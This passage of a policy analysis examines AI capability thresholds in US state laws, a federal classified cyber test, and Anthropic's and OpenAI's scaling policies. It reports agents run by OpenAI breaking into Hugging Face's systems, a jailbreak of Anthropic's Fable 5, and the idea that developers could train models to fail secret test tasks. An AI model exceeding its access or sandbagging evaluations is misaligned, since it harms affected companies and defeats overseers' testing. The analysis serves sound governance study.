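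The law does not specify which test score or ability indicates such a risk. A developer can set its own capability threshold and later raise it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so developers have a reason to promise less in it.

### Who asked for what

An earlier draft of SB 53 also used a training cost of $100 million as a threshold. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, criticized this test in a letter that the California Senate Rules Committee reproduced. The association argued that the test could cover harmless systems while missing smaller dangerous ones, and that it did not account for the changing price of compute. The association wanted a threshold based on what a model can do and how people use it. It also objected that detailed safety protocols would burden start-ups.

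The final law drops the cost test and exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from writing a framework. This addresses the complaint about start-ups, but the legislature did not adopt the capability threshold that Chamber of Progress had proposed. The committee's analysis gives no reason for the change, so the letter may not have caused it.

Safety groups did not get everything they wanted from these laws. Secure AI Project, a non-profit that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the 10^26 threshold, arguing that it would affect only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training. It also supported letting the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but under the final law a state department may only recommend changes to the legislature. Advocates also pushed for mandatory audits, but these were dropped in both California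 and New York, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, legislative leaders agreed to replace its cost thresholds with California's revenue test, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 (Loring 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*). The amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York kept its stricter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. It also exempted accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research.

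Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, backed SB 315 throughout its passage, and that the House approved it 110 to 0. TechNet, an industry coalition, objected to the bill's audit requirement because auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. Secure AI supported the requirement. Lawmakers kept the audits but postponed them, and clarified who could carry them out and how auditors would protect confidential information, in response to concerns from Anthropic, Secure AI and others. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

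The auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law's framework requirements. Their audits could reveal that a developer ignores its own capability threshold, but not necessarily that the threshold is too high. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should be able to choose their own criteria instead of only checking a developer's preferred approach. They also write that the most demanding kinds of audit, which could rule out serious deception by the developer, are not yet feasible.

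OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for SB 315 is weak evidence of the compute threshold they would prefer. A company that regularly trains models well above 10^26 FLOP would face SB 315's duties even if the threshold were several times higher or lower, so it has more reason to care about the duties themselves. The duties also resemble what the leading companies already do. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks before the law required them. The threshold matters more to companies near 10^26 FLOP or $500 million in revenue.

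### Channels of influence

Letters and votes show only the public part of lobbying. To study the rest, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, the interviewers showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

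The experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, for example by presenting a company's voluntary safety policy as a model for regulation. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and industry funding of academic research came up in 10. In nine, experts described companies withholding information about their systems or sharing it selectively. This could matter a great deal for thresholds because developers know far more than legislators about their models' compute and capabilities.

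Most of the experts who discussed outcomes worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none at all. One European interviewee described attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the European Union's law so that it would cover fewer models. Another expert pointed to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation. The opposite concern, that large companies might use regulation to keep out competitors, came up in only three interviews. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might support a law that made its existing practices mandatory, because it would have to change little while its rivals would be forced to match it.

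The later state laws fit both the account of agenda-setting and the staffer's suggestion, since they require frameworks that leading developers had invented. But legislators may also have chosen the frameworks because they existed and seemed workable. Wei and colleagues note that self-regulation can be beneficial, and most of their interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

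The study's sample was also small and not random, and the interviewers asked about harmful influence, so they were likely to hear about it. The interviews took place before California's legislature passed SB 1047, so they cannot show what changed any of the thresholds in the state laws. The interviews are better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often they succeed.

### Revising the number

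The threshold of 10^26 operations has not changed since 2023. Like the European threshold, it covers more models as training runs grow, but better algorithms let developers build more capable models without reaching it.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It has to consider how simple each definition is, whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Bommasani and colleagues recommended much the same criteria. Only the legislature can change the law, so even a well-supported recommendation could take a long time to have an effect.

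A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will recommend updates in a yearly report starting in January 2028, according to the State Senate's text of the act. The office can also make rules, but the 10^26 figure is in the statute itself.

A federal threshold could change California's threshold sooner. The state's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53, and the act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

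## The United States government's classified test of cyber capability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a federal threshold based on a model's cyber capabilities instead of its training compute. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of War, sets the threshold using a classified test, and developers choose whether to submit their models. Later that month, before the test was due, the government used export controls against two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models.

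### How the order works

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could strengthen their defences first. The administration was by then considering a review of such models before release. An early draft of Trump's executive order on AI would have made the review mandatory. A later draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, gave the government 90 days with each model, and the final order allows 30 days. A law-firm analysis, Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, describes this as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

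The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a review framework and a benchmark, which is a classified process for assessing "advanced cyber capabilities". The Director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency.

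The order specifies no score and does not mention training compute, so it could cover a small but dangerous model that falls below the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. It would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. The order counts the 30 days from this release to partners, although news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 October, the government's access would begin on 1 September at the earliest. The order does not specify how to choose the partners or how long they should have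 the model before the public gets it.

The framework is voluntary in that developers may decline to take part without penalty. The order does not require participants to hold back a model that the government considers dangerous, so crossing the threshold has light consequences. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before release. That limit applies only to that section and leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

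### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The ban included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive under its export control powers, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic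 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The article describes the directive as the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no advantage over tools already available. This account comes from Anthropic, whose products the government had stopped. The company also says that the directive gave no details of the danger.

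Much of the disagreement concerned a safety buffer. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block risky requests, and Anthropic had deliberately set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. The company argued that the buffer had worked, because the jailbreak had reached only into it and left the protection against dangerous requests intact. The government may have seen the same event as a warning that users would soon get further. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks, and it wrote that a standard requiring action on every such jailbreak would essentially stop new releases if applied to the whole industry.

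Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Export controls had therefore produced something close to mandatory clearance, which Executive Order 14409 rules out under its own framework.

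The suspension also revealed a limitation of testing capability alone. A test of the underlying model would give the same result for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though their safeguards made one much harder to misuse than the other. The order asks the agencies to assess capabilities and does not mention developers' safeguards. Anthropic has since offered to let the government test both capabilities and safeguards before release.

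### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June but released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested this limit, and it cites no legal order. Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI says it told the government which partners were taking part, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reports that Washington approved about 20 partners. Republic World's *OpenAI's New GPT-5.6 Models Are Here* adds that OpenAI had briefed officials for a month and had not expected such a firm cap.

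| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Form of intervention | Export control directive | Government request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Main concern | A way round the safeguards | Not stated by the government; OpenAI reported a large gain in capability |
| Immediate effect | All users lost access | About 20 partners gained access |

The government wanted tighter limits on Sol even though OpenAI had assessed the model as below "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. This is some evidence that officials preferred a stricter limit than OpenAI did, but it is not conclusive, because OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a gradual release, including that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model.

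### What the companies asked for

OpenAI accepted the restricted preview as a short-term step towards a wider release, which it expected within weeks. It did not want such restrictions to become the "long-term default", because they kept useful tools from customers and people defending computer systems. It said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers".

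In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. When the controls ended, it called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

Under the voluntary framework, a company that submits a model may have to delay its release while a rival that declines can go ahead. A rule that applied equally to all companies would remove this disadvantage. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, citing The New York Times, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were giving the government early access before the order, with Meta the only holdout.

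The objection is that companies that help define a threshold may gain from it. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government as officials developed the order's approach, and it has offered to supply tests they could apply across the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also commented on a draft of the framework, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report that draws on the American news site Axios.

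Suppose the leading companies' best models score 80 on a cyber test and their rivals' best models score 60. With a threshold of 70, only the leaders' models are reviewed. Lowering the threshold to 50 could delay the rivals without adding any burden for the leaders' best models, which are already covered. The leaders might therefore prefer a lower threshold than safety requires, unless it also covered too many of their own smaller models.

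No public evidence shows that any company sought such an advantage in this framework. The leading developers know a great deal about how their models behave, so a test designed without them would probably be worse. The risk is greater if they help choose the threshold as well as the test's tasks.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the process against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the decision.

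### The argument over secrecy

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but would not say what it contained, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration planned to brief companies the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, and that companies left out of the briefing could face a difficult choice about whether to join.

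In September the framework was in use but still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman said OpenAI had submitted its new model, Astra, and called the process "productive". Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether a company took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework.

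The government has good reason to keep the test tasks secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to fail those tasks while leaving it able to carry out other attacks. The model would then score below the threshold without being any safer. Publishing detailed tasks might also give attackers useful information.

This argument is weaker if developers can see the test. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers, and tportal reports that those who need the criteria and the testing method will receive them. If developers also receive the tasks, the companies with the most reason to train for the test will be able to, while the public still knows nothing about it. Agencies could avoid this by giving a developer its results without the tasks. Some of the secrecy also appears to go beyond what security requires, since an official told Axios that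 the White House would not necessarily publish unclassified material.

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot check where the threshold is or whether it has moved. Executive Order 14409 does not require the NSA to publish and justify changes to the threshold, whereas California requires companies to do so when they change their safety frameworks.

The NSA may come under pressure to raise the threshold as more models exceed it. Because the test is classified, outsiders could not tell whether the Director had raised it because of good evidence, to reduce the workload, or to satisfy developers. They also could not check whether the government had held every company to the same standard.

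The government could keep the tasks secret and still publish how many models it has tested, how many were above the threshold, and when and why the threshold changed. This information would not prove that the threshold was right, but Congress and the public would at least know when the NSA had relaxed it.

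## Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research

Unlike the NSA, which keeps its thresholds secret, Anthropic publishes its capability thresholds, but it decides for itself whether its models have crossed them. The thresholds are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it adopted in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. In February 2026 it gave up its pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and in November it reported that it had reached its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of its own research.

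### How a capability leads to safeguards

Early versions of the policy matched capabilities to packages of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the ordinary package, and ASL-3 added tighter security against model theft and stronger barriers to misuse, such as classifiers.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025, the company could deploy a model if it was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds for ASL-2 safeguards to be enough, or if it had passed a threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. A model whose abilities were uncertain also needed the ASL-3 safeguards, so Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough from the thresholds before relying on ASL-2. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and they were not ready, Anthropic had to delay deployment until they were.

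The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, lists four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one for automated research. For each, it sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are generally stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

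| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, tests fixed in advance, sixfold buffer | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research; drops the sixfold buffer; tests at least every six months instead of three | Mixed |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold into two levels | Stricter |
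| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the pledge to pause with conditional commitments; adds regular risk reports | Mixed |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Defines the research threshold by the pace of progress, not by researchers' productivity | Clearer, and harder to cross |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews | Stricter |
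| 3.3 | May 2026 | Narrows the threshold for novel weapons | Looser |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold; requires Anthropic to disclose that it has redacted a risk report | Mixed |

### The sixfold safety buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic was to design its tests so that they triggered a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra training compute.

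The sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold increase in effective compute after which Anthropic had to repeat its tests. For example, if danger begins at 60 units, the warning threshold is 10. A model that reaches 9.9 units passes the test, and Anthropic can scale it up to about 40 units before testing again, which is well below 60.

A compute buffer gives less warning when progress speeds up. In the current policy's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, from a threefold gain in compute multiplied by a threefold gain from algorithms. At that rate, developers cross a sixfold buffer in about ten months. At twice the speed, they would cross it in about five.

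Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

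Instead of using the buffer, Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, based on informal estimates of how much further training and research would improve it. This was more honest than claiming precision the tests lacked, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether an unstated buffer has shrunk. Heim and Koessler's suggested tenfold buffer would have the same measurement problem if a developer applied it to capabilities.

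### The pledge to pause

Anthropic says it made the February 2026 change in response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

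Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and it will delay until it matches them. In other situations, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one.

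"Highly capable" here refers only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold would trigger neither commitment. The collective action argument is weakest in this case, because if only Anthropic's model could replace a weapons specialist, a pause would remove that danger until a rival caught up.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin's wider criticism of the company by listing costly decisions it had made, including very strict biological filtering and the delay of Claude Mythos. These examples show that Anthropic sometimes restrains itself voluntarily, but they do not replace a promise that outsiders could hold it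 to when restraint becomes more expensive.

GovAI takes a middle position. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it would not follow, and it expects the effect of the change to depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. If Anthropic would have broken the old pledge under pressure, the public has lost less than the pledge's wording suggests. Nobody can verify whether it would have, because Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it was tested.

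The revisions also narrowed the list of dangers. Earlier versions named cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for them, and the current list omits them. It also has no separate threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons, which earlier versions grouped with chemical and biological ones. Anthropic used its own discretion when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview over the model's cyber capabilities, and outsiders had no published threshold to judge the decision by. OpenAI's policy does include levels for cyber capability.

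### The two biological thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. Its policy at the time required ASL-3 safeguards in that situation.

In the same month, Anthropic lowered its ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to protect against, whereas the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from many people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. The argument is plausible for this threat, but the change made the standard easier to meet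 just as the company first had to meet it.

The present policy separates two levels, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its model assessments.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-funded team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
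| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replaces the scarce expertise of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic's own plan | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | The same strength of safeguards over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers |

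Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so the model needs ASL-3 safeguards. If a later model reached CB-2, Anthropic would extend these safeguards to more kinds of requests. It recommends that the industry go further and adopt protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably. Anthropic could therefore reach CB-2 and carry out its own plan in full without meeting the standard it considers necessary for the industry.

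CB-2 is also harder to reach than the threshold it replaced. Until May 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped the attackers in question. Now it must functionally substitute for a scarce expert. A model that halves the time a well-funded team needs but leaves the team dependent on a specialist might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat that concerns it. This claim has some merit, because "significant" help is vague and many useful scientific tools could provide it. Still, the change allows more dangerous models to remain below the threshold.

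These thresholds matter only if the safeguards work. According to the Russian article *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its classifiers against biological weapons had not operated on its platforms for collecting human feedback from May 2025, the month it announced the stronger safeguards, to April 2026. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 vetted contractors had held 133 million conversations on these platforms. Anthropic later used another of its models to search the transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 as suspicious, and Anthropic found no clear malicious use.

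Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get past the classifiers. Anthropic compared the system with the public reward programmes it ran between April and September 2026, and concluded that the system had met the goal of matching or exceeding the participants' collective ability. Such a system can find weaknesses in a classifier, but it can't detect a platform where the classifier is switched off.

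### What the trials found

Anthropic based its May 2025 decision partly on an uplift study it had run, in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon and experts graded them. Participants with only the internet scored about 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored about 63 per cent, roughly 2.5 times as high. Anthropic judged this close enough to a worrying level that it could not rule out the danger. But the study graded only written plans, and a good plan can still fail in a laboratory.

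Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them a series of laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four people in the group with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group.

The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the work, and the sample is too small to show that AI did not help. Even if AI truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would fail to detect the effect about seven times in ten, by a standard approximation.

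Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval, 0.74 to 2.62, ranges from AI reducing the likelihood of success by about a quarter to making it more than two and a half times as likely.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not guide most beginners through this kind of work, since about 95 per cent of the participants who had access to them failed. It is weaker evidence about the people most likely to cause a catastrophe, who may be unusually talented or persistent, may have months instead of weeks, and need to succeed only once. Even a small increase in the success rate could matter if very many people have access to the model.

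A developer can therefore accept the null result and still apply stronger safeguards. The trial tested whether AI measurably helped ordinary novices, but Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that a model was far from dangerous, and an interval that extends to 2.62 does not show that. Omitting necessary safeguards is also a far worse error than adding needless ones, because it could contribute to mass death, while needless safeguards cost money and frustrate biologists whose harmless questions the classifiers block.

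If a failure to rule out danger always justified more restrictions, no trial of realistic size could ever justify lifting them, and a developer could restrict any model indefinitely. A precautionary threshold is easier to defend if the developer states in advance what result would lead it to lift the restrictions. The current policy doesn't do this for either biological threshold.

No published laboratory trial appears to have repeated the test with models from 2026. The finding that Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1 therefore rests on Anthropic's own assessment, which the 2025 trial can neither confirm nor refute. The trial also has little relevance to CB-2, which concerns trained teams with money rather than novices.

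### Doubling the pace of AI research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 because AI that speeds up its own development could advance faster than people can test it. From early 2025, the policy set a lower threshold at AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one at AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer included the entry-level threshold.

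The current threshold for automated AI research is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

Doubling the pace means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. Two years of such growth multiply it by

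9 × 9 = 81,

so a doubled pace would be an 81-fold increase in one year, and not an 18-fold one.

The company compares the actual pace of progress with two baselines: the pace it would expect now without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

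The second baseline makes a large difference. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index. Other sources of progress then weaken, and the gain would fall to 5 points without AI, but AI tools keep it at 10. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that this case would not count; the gain would have to reach 20 points a year. The threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is poor evidence of that. But a company in this position would already depend heavily on AI to do its research, which creates other risks, such as staff losing track of how their models are built.

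Anthropic measures progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

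The estimate of 1.9 is just short of double, but the interval extends well to either side of 2. The choice of baseline also adds doubt. If AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research somewhat before October 2025, research without AI would have been slower than it was in METR's comparison period, and the true ratio would be higher.

Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If they were right, productivity rose 12-fold while progress less than doubled. Researchers may be waiting for chips to run their experiments, or spending the extra effort on less valuable work. They may also be overestimating the gain, since the figure comes from informal polls and interviews. The gap between productivity and progress supports Anthropic's decision in version 3.1 to measure progress directly.

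### A company that grades itself

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who both have a large stake in the company's success, make the final judgement on each risk report. The officer is Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The policy requires a full outside review only if either the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or the report covers a model beyond the research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions.

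Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning more than with its conclusions about danger. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 risk report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR considered one piece of evidence, a staff survey, weak because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging such things. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the case relied substantially on non-public evidence.

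In August, Anthropic reported that the pace had increased by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

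The result was so close to the threshold that the exact wording of the definition matters. Anthropic narrowed that definition on 8 July, a week before the August report's cutoff date for assessing its models. The company's published reason is sensible, and the timing does not show that it wanted to avoid crossing the threshold, but it helps explain why outsiders might distrust a threshold that the same company defines, measures and revises.

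Anthropic's position then changed within days. On 2 November it told the US securities regulator, in filings for its planned share sale, that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 10 November Anthropic told the regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

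The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Counting expected doublings provides some of the early warning that the sixfold buffer once did. Benchmark scores reveal acceleration only after the research behind them is finished, and Anthropic admits that it has previously failed to notice an acceleration in time. But outsiders have more difficulty checking a forecast, and the filing does not name the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

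Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and only someone who has seen the redacted material can judge how much of the redaction it justifies.

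METR is fairly well placed to do so, since it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. The terms of access vary. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an earlier review of another part of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A reviewer who needs the company's permission may still hesitate to write something that would lead the company to deny it access next time.

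Crossing the research threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan calls for ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and comprehensive logs of AI development, which AI systems search for signs of sabotage or theft. The remaining commitments to delay may not apply, because they depend on what competitors are doing and on a model being "highly capable", and Anthropic has not said that any model qualifies. Zinner reports that the company is still evaluating the implications. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that it is also considering revising the policy again to preserve human control over frontier model development.

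## OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cyber capability

OpenAI's policy has two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical, while Anthropic's current policy has none. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and declared one Critical in September. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The agents ran on an unreleased model, so safeguards that OpenAI applies only at release could not have stopped them.

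### What the two levels mean

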